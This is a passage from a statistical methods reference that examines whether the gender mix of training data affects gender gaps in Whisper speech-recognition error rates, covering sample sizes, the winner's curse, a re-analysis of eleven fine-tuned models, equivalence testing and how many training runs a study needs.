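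The differences between gender mixes are much smaller than 10 points, but speakers also vary less on LibriSpeech than on Fair-Speech. *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR* (2026) gives results for Whisper small on LibriSpeech without fine-tuning, with the recordings grouped to approximate individual speakers. The average WER per group was 5.01 per cent, and a tenth of the groups had a WER above 8.43 per cent. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Detecting a one-point gender gap would then take

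$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2.7^2}{1^2} \approx 115$$

women and the same number of men. With 17 women and 16 men, the smallest gap that a test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 2.6 points. None of the eleven fine-tuned Whisper models had a gap wider than 1.9.

The number of speakers needed may be larger, because speakers usually differ more when error rates are higher. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the average, a recogniser with a WER of 9 per cent would need about 370 speakers of each gender. Longer recordings cannot make up for too few speakers, because they make the estimate of each person's WER more precise, as Herron and colleagues note, but do not reduce the real differences between people.

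One unusual speaker can have a large effect on a small group's average WER. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. Nine had WERs between about 6 and 8.5 per cent, but the full range was 3.06 to 32.39 per cent. Leaving out the person with the highest WER would lower the average from 9.9 to about 8 per cent.

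Herron and colleagues suggest removing such outliers, and in their Fair-Speech analysis they excluded speakers more than three standard deviations from the average. This makes group averages more stable, but if a recogniser fails badly with more men than women, removing those speakers would also hide part of the gap.

### Two results for the same Whisper model

The gap can change even when the model and the test speakers stay the same. In February and November 2025, ElGhazaly and colleagues published results for Whisper small without fine-tuning on LibriSpeech's "other" test set:

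| Paper | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 11.69% | 9.07% | −2.62 points |
| November 2025 | 7.31% | 7.91% | +0.60 points |

The gap changed direction and moved by 3.2 points, more than its range across the eleven gender mixes. Neither the seed nor the speakers can explain this, because the team did not train the model before either test and used the same recordings in both.

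Text normalisation, the conversion of both texts to one style before scoring, is a possible cause. For the November paper, ElGhazaly and colleagues used software that applies OpenAI's normalisation rules, but they do not mention normalisation in the February paper. Normalisation can change WER a lot. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), average WER was 21.83 per cent without normalisation, 11.29 per cent after converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation, and 10.16 per cent with OpenAI's fuller Whisper rules.

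However, the Sheffield team must have done some normalisation for the February results, at least matching the letter case. LibriSpeech's transcripts are in capitals without punctuation, while Whisper produces ordinary sentences, so a direct comparison would count almost every word as an error. If the team also removed punctuation, they can only have left out smaller steps, such as converting numbers, contractions and British spellings.

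In the 2024 study, those steps removed a tenth of the errors. Between the two Sheffield papers, women's WER fell by 37 per cent and men's by 13 per cent. Normalisation could explain this only if the women's passages contained many more numbers, contractions or British spellings than the men's. This is possible, since the women and men read different books, but the published results do not show whether they did.

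Another possible cause is decoding, the step in which the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025), in *Quantizing Whisper*, also tested Whisper small without fine-tuning. Their WER on the clean test set was 3.48 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported. On the harder "other" set it was 11.88 per cent, compared with OpenAI's 7.6 per cent. A general difference in formatting rules should have raised both figures, so something else may have affected the harder recordings.

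Söhler and colleagues also shrank the model by storing its weights with less numerical precision. Two 8-bit versions had similar WERs on the clean set, 3.41 and 3.72 per cent, but 10.65 and 13.67 per cent on the harder "other" set. Results on harder recordings can therefore change by several percentage points for technical reasons unrelated to gender.

A mistake in the gender labels could also explain the change of direction. One table in the February paper lists 46 test chapters read by women and 44 by men, while another has these numbers the other way round. If the two WERs for the original model were also swapped, the gap would be +2.62 points, in the same direction as in November but still more than four times as wide. There is no direct evidence that the WERs were swapped.

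### The sources of variation compared

The choice of test collection matters more than any of these technical differences. In the November paper, the gap for the original Whisper small ranged from +0.6 points on LibriSpeech to +8.2 on Fair-Speech, where the speakers' ethnic mix explains part of the gap. Fair-Speech results also vary with the sample. The +8.2 figure comes from a held-out tenth of the collection, while Ginjala and colleagues measured a gap of +6.8 points for the same model on Fair-Speech in their earlier benchmark.

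The sizes below come from different models and measures, so they are only rough guides:

| Source of variation | Typical size | Does a bootstrap over utterances capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Differences of up to about 0.53 in the ratio of the two genders' WERs on Fair-Speech | No |
| Choice of training speakers | About 0.6 points in the gap and 2.5 points in overall WER across three 50-50 sets | No |
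| Choice of test speakers | About ±1.8 points in the gap with 17 women and 16 men, if speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 2.7 points | Only partly, and the interval is too narrow |
| Choice of utterances from the same speakers | Smaller with longer recordings | Yes |
| Text normalisation | About 1 point of WER between simple and full rules; effect on the gap unknown | No |
| All differences between the two Whisper tests | 3.2 points in the gap | No |
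| Test collection | Gaps from +0.6 to +8.2 points for one model | No |

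## How to test whether a best mix is real

If eleven gender mixes all had the same true gap, one of them would still have the smallest measured gap in any single experiment. That mix's result is partly luck, so a repeat would probably give a larger gap. Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it grows with the number of close competitors.

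The bias depends on the noise, meaning how much results vary when the true value stays the same. Suppose eleven recognisers have the same true word error rate (WER) and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of the eleven measured WERs will be 1.6 points below the true value on average.

Only noise that differs between candidates can affect which one wins. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias in software that automatically searches for a good classifier. The bias rose from 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with 2 candidates to 0.27 with 80, while the upper limit from a standard formula was 1.30. All the candidates were tested on the same examples, so an easy or hard test set moved their scores together and didn't help any of them win. The eleven Whisper models also shared a test set, so the choice of mix depends less on which speakers happened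 to be in it than on chance differences in training.

A mix of 60 or 70 per cent women could be the best of the eleven even if its published results overstate how well it works. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates overestimating the chosen option from choosing the wrong one.

### The eleven Whisper gaps re-analysed

The following figures are this reference's own calculations from the results ElGhazaly and colleagues published for their eleven fine-tuned models. The models' gender gaps have a mean of +0.58 points and a standard deviation of 0.76.

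That standard deviation mixes noise with any real effect of the gender mix. To separate them, one can compare each model with its neighbour. If the true gap changes smoothly, it should differ little between, say, 30 and 40 per cent women, so most of the difference between those two results is noise. *Optimal-k difference sequence in nonparametric regression* (2022) gives a formula for this that the statistician John Rice proposed in 1984:

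$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_{i+1}-Y_i)^2$$

Here $Y_i$ is the gap for the $i$-th mix and $n$ is 11. The 2 is there because the difference between two noisy results has twice the variance of one result. From 0 to 100 per cent women, the ten changes in the gap are +1.53, −1.01, +0.33, −1.57, +1.22, −0.35, +0.10, +0.45, +0.62 and +0.63 points. Their squares add up to 8.54, so

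$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{8.54}{20}} \approx 0.65$$

Noise of 0.65 points accounts for most of the overall spread of 0.76.

If the gender mix had no effect, and every model had a true gap of +0.58 points, with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.65 points), a single model's measured gap would have about an 8 per cent chance of falling within 0.1 points of zero. With eleven models, the chance that at least one gap would fall in that range is about 61 per cent. The smallest of the eleven gaps, ignoring direction, would average about 0.1 points.

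The smallest published gaps were 0.06 points with no women in the training data and 0.09 points with 60 per cent women. If the mix had no effect, two or more of the eleven gaps would be that close to zero about one time in five. In that case, a new model trained on the chosen mix would have an average gap of about 0.7 points, ignoring direction.

The low overall WER at 70 per cent women is the better argument for a female majority, so it needs a separate check. Overall WER averages 8.88 per cent across the eleven models, with a standard deviation of 0.72 points. Rice's formula estimates the noise at 0.81 points, slightly more than the standard deviation, so neighbouring mixes were no more alike than distant ones. If all eleven models were equally good, that much noise would produce a lowest WER of 7.6 per cent on average, which is close to the 7.58 per cent for the model trained on 70 per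 cent women.

### Fitting a trend

Testing for a trend uses all eleven results instead of only the best one. A straight line fitted to the gaps rises by 0.08 points for every ten-point increase in women's share. The correlation is 0.36, with a p-value of about 0.27, so a slope at least this steep would appear about a quarter of the time if the mix had no effect. The line reaches a gap of zero at −20 per cent women, which is impossible, and the smallest gap it predicts for any possible mix is at 0 per cent women.

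A parabola, unlike a straight line, can show a gap that narrows towards the middle of the range and then widens again. It fits somewhat better than the line, with a p-value of about 0.07 for the curvature. Its lowest point is a gap of +0.09 points at 41 per cent women, but leaving out the model trained on 10 per cent women moves that point to 32 per cent. Neither curve supports a best mix of 60 to 70 per cent women, but an estimate that moves this far when one model is left out is weak evidence for any particular mix.

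The lack of a significant trend does not prove that the mix has no effect. The 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from −0.08 to +0.24 points per ten-point increase in the share of women, so going from no women to all women could raise the gap by as much as 2.4 points. The interval does exclude a slope as steep as the one in the invented example with equal error floors, where the gap rose by about 0.5 points for each ten-point increase, roughly twice the upper limit. Fine-tuned Whisper seems much less sensitive to the mix than the recogniser in that example.

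The gap also grows at every step from 60 to 100 per cent women. If the order were random, five particular results would be in ascending order only one time in 120. But there are seven stretches of five neighbouring mixes, so the chance of such a run somewhere could be as high as 6 per cent, and higher still if shorter or longer runs would also have counted as a pattern. The noise may also be uneven, since nearly nine tenths of the sum of squares comes from the five steps below 50 per cent. From 50 per cent upwards, the formula gives noise of only 0.33 points, and the rise looks real compared with that. Testing whether the noise really differs between the halves would require more than one model per mix.

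### Training many recognisers at each mix

The eleven-mix experiment needs repeating with many models trained at each mix. Alloula and colleagues used a design in other fields that is a good template, with eleven mixes, a fixed amount of data and nine runs per mix. With noise of 0.65 points, nine runs per mix would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 points between the gaps at two mixes.

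Every training set should have the same number of speakers and hours. Every model should have the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, with enough steps to cover its whole training set. Otherwise something other than the gender mix could cause a difference between the models, as with the two Fair-Speech models, whose learning rates differed by a factor of 100.

Each mix also needs several speaker draws, which the original set size does not allow. The all-women set contained every chapter read by a woman in LibriSpeech's training data, leaving none for a second draw. Researchers could solve this with smaller sets, holding back 300 of LibriSpeech's 1,128 women and 300 of its 1,210 men for testing and training on 500 of the others, or about 206 hours of speech. Two random draws with 70 per cent women would then share about 148 of their 350 women. This overlap would make the draws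 more alike than independent samples, so they would somewhat understate the noise.

Training each draw with several seeds shows how much of the noise comes from the speakers and how much from the training process. If there are $D$ draws and $S$ seeds for each, the variance of the average gap at one mix is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{D S}$$

Using more seeds per draw of training data reduces only the noise from seeds, while using more draws also reduces the noise from draws. Suppose the two sources contribute equally. Averaging 42 runs, made up of 14 draws with three seeds each, is then only as precise as averaging 21 runs that each use a new draw and a new seed. It would therefore make sense to train each of, say, six draws with the same four seeds in a pilot study, and then use a new draw and a new seed for every run of the main study.

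Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) give similar advice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They found that varying more sources of randomness at once made comparisons that use little computation more reliable. These comparisons came closer to an ideal one, which would also repeat the search for training settings every time, while using 1/51 of the computation.

### A model of the errors

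The results would contain several layers of variation, since each training run transcribes many utterances from many speakers. A mixed-effects model estimates these layers together. It combines fixed effects, such as gender, with random effects, such as how hard each speaker is to recognise. The model that Liu and colleagues used for LibriSpeech could be extended to many training runs. If $\lambda_{ijk}$ is the expected number of errors when run $k$ transcribes utterance $j$ by speaker $i$, then

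$$\log \lambda_{ijk} = \log N_{ij} + f_{g(i)}(s_k) + r_i + u_{g(i),k}$$

As before, $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the utterance and $r_i$ describes the speaker. The new terms are $f_{g(i)}$, a smooth curve for the speaker's gender that depends on women's share $s_k$ of the training data, and $u_{g(i),k}$, the chance variation in run $k$'s results for that gender. The last term can be split into effects of the draw and the seed.

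The speaker term in a mixed-effects model prevents many false alarms. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups with equal true error rates and 100 speakers in each. When speakers differed most, an ordinary bootstrap found a significant difference in 43 per cent of the simulations, while the mixed-effects model found one in 5 per cent, the expected rate.

The text also matters, because women and men in LibriSpeech read different books. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, on the same 33 speakers used to test the eleven Whisper models. Men's WER was 1.16 times women's, which looked significant when the analysis did not account for differences between speakers. Adding a speaker term lowered the ratio to 1.13 (interval 0.88 to 1.45), and also allowing for the content of each sentence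 lowered it to 1.02 (interval 0.81 to 1.29).

### An interval for the best mix

A recommendation such as "60 per cent women" needs an uncertainty range for the share of women. Researchers can estimate one by repeatedly resampling the speaker draws and the test speakers, refitting the two curves, and recording which mix comes out best. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of those best mixes form an approximate interval. If it ran from 25 to 90 per cent women, the study would not have located a best mix, even if one mix looked clearly best in a table.

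Researchers have to decide before the test whether "best" means the smallest gap, the lowest worst-group error or the lowest average error. The mix with the smallest gap is the hardest to locate, because the result depends on how the test speakers compare with women and men in general. With 115 test speakers of each gender and a standard deviation of 2.7 points between speakers, the measured gap is uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction. In the example with equal floors, where the gap changes quickly with the mix, the women's share that gives a zero gap is therefore uncertain by about 16 percentage points. Reducing that uncertainty to 5 points would take more than 1,100 test speakers of each gender.

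The uncertainty about the best mix could be much larger for fine-tuned Whisper. If the gap really changes by 0.08 points for each ten-point increase in women's share, as in the fitted line, the same 0.7 points of uncertainty correspond to 84 percentage points of women's share, nearly the whole range. When the gap barely depends on the mix, the experiment can't show which mix makes it smallest, and the choice also matters little.

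### Choosing on one test set and confirming on another

The simplest protection against the winner's curse is to choose the mix on one group of test speakers and report its results on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated choosing the best of 3 to 50 versions of a system. Scores on the data used for choosing were too high, and this bias grew with the number of versions. Repeatedly splitting the data, choosing on one part and scoring on the other, kept the bias within 0.4 percentage points.

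The data must be split by speaker, since a recogniser that happens to suit one man's voice will do well on his other recordings too. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes a suitable split for a different speech task: half of the data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the reported results, with no speaker in more than one part.

Testing the chosen model on new speakers removes only part of the luck. If the model had a fortunate draw of training speakers, it will probably do well on the second test too. To confirm a mix, researchers need to train new models on it with new draws and seeds, and train the same number of new models at 50-50 for comparison. Several models are needed because results can vary even when the mix stays the same, as with Garnerin and colleagues' three 50-50 sets, whose overall WERs differed by up to 2.5 points.

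LibriSpeech has only 146 speakers set aside for development and testing, so it would help to hold some speakers out of the training data and test on them too. Repeating the test on another collection would show whether the best mix depends on the kind of speech.

### Comparing mixes on the same speakers

Testing every model on the same speakers makes the comparison between mixes far more precise, because a paired analysis uses only the change in each speaker's WER. Suppose a man with a poor microphone has a WER of 20 per cent with a model trained on 50 per cent women and 21 per cent with one trained on 70 per cent women. The microphone raises his WER with both models, so the one-point change is better evidence about the mix than either WER alone.

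Liu and Peng's blockwise bootstrap repeatedly resamples the speakers and calculates the difference between two recognisers' WERs on the same resampled set. An unusually difficult set raises both WERs, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out.

Testing both models on the same speakers can greatly reduce the number of speakers needed. Suppose again that WER has a standard deviation of 2.7 points between speakers, and that two models' WERs for the same speakers have a correlation of 0.9. The change in each speaker's WER between the models then has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Detecting a 0.4-point change in the gender gap between two particular models would take about 140 speakers of each gender, compared with about 1,400 if each model had its own test speakers.

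Pairing does not help to locate a gap of zero, because that still depends on who is in the test.

Researchers can also pair the training sets, as Garnerin and colleagues did with their overlapping sets of books. If a particular group of women makes good training material, both models in a pair benefit. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing programs, paired its runs by seed and gives a formula for the number of pairs needed:

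$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference and $V$ is the variance of the differences within pairs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the formula for test speakers.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Eleven mixes form 55 pairs. If each comparison has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, at least one is quite likely to look significant by chance. With noise of 0.65 points, two models chosen in advance must differ by about 1.8 points, or 2.77 times the noise, to count as different. But the largest and smallest of eleven equally good results are, on average, 3.17 times the noise apart, so the most extreme pair would usually pass a test meant for a single pair. For this reason, Ginjala and colleagues treat the widest gap among their six seeds only as a measure of effect size.

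With eleven results, a fair threshold for the widest difference between any two is 4.55 times the noise, or about 3.0 points. The widest difference among the Whisper gaps was below that threshold, at 2.67 points, between the models trained on 40 and 100 per cent women.

A simpler method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of comparisons. If 50-50 is compared with each of the other ten mixes, each comparison would need a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The correction can also widen the intervals around the eleven Whisper gaps so that, 95 per cent of the time, they should all contain their true values. Each interval then extends about 1.85 points in either direction, and all eleven include the average gap of 0.58.

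Ginjala and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. This method suits a search for promising mixes. The final test is better limited to one comparison, between 50-50 and the mix chosen in the first stage, because a single comparison needs no correction.

### Testing whether 50-50 is as good

A developer may only want to know whether a balanced set is good enough. A non-significant difference does not show that it is, because too little data can also produce that result. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

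An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers first decide how large a difference would matter in practice, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The method is called two one-sided tests because it runs one test for each direction. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes an equivalent rule, which requires the 90 per cent interval for the difference to lie entirely within the chosen limits.

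Suppose the limits are 0.4 points of gender gap in either direction, or about one word in 250. The Whisper models trained on 50 and 60 per cent women had gaps of +0.44 and +0.09 points, a difference of −0.35. With one run each and noise of 0.65 points, the 90 per cent interval for that difference runs from −1.9 to +1.2. Lakens calls a result like this undetermined. The interval includes zero, so there is no evidence that the mixes differ, but it also extends well beyond 0.4 in both directions, so there is no evidence that they are equivalent.

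Researchers need to fix the limits for equivalence before anyone sees the results. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, tested whether giving a recogniser names and background information improved its transcripts of old interviews. They registered their hypotheses and analysis code in advance. For one OpenAI model, the interval for the change in WER ran from −1.1 to +1.0 points. They acknowledge that this narrow interval does not establish equivalence, because they had not registered a limit for it and because, when they repeated some transcriptions, the results varied by more than the differences they were studying.

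If the only worry is that a 50-50 split might be worse, one of the two tests is enough. A single test suits WER better than the gender gap, because the gap can be too large in either direction.

### How many training runs

The formula that Herron and colleagues use for test speakers also works for training runs, with the noise between runs in place of the variation between speakers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference between the gaps at two mixes, researchers would need

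$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.65^2}{0.4^2} \approx 42$$

runs at each mix, or 84 in total. Lakens gives a similar formula for equivalence tests, which assumes that the true difference is zero.

| Difference in the gender gap | Runs per mix to detect it | Runs per mix to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 166 | 181 |
| 0.4 points | 42 | 46 |
| 0.8 points | 11 | 12 |
| 1.0 points | 7 | 8 |

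To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the 0.4-point difference, a study would need 69 runs per mix. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows a similar increase for programs that carry out tasks, from 9 runs to 15 to detect a two-point improvement. Pairing models can reduce the number of runs needed. If the gaps of paired models had a correlation of 0.5, 21 pairs would be enough, or 42 runs in total.

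The first stage does not need all 462 runs it would take to repeat each of the eleven mixes 42 times. Fitting a smooth curve across the mixes lets the results from neighbouring mixes inform the estimate for each one, so fewer runs per mix could narrow the range before the final comparison.

The figure of 42 runs per mix depends on a noise estimate based on only ten differences between neighbouring mixes. The true noise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3 points, which would mean about 20 to 170 runs per mix. Using smaller training sets than the original ones might increase the noise, while testing on more than 33 speakers should reduce it. A pilot with a few dozen runs at 50-50 would measure the noise directly before anyone commits to the full study.
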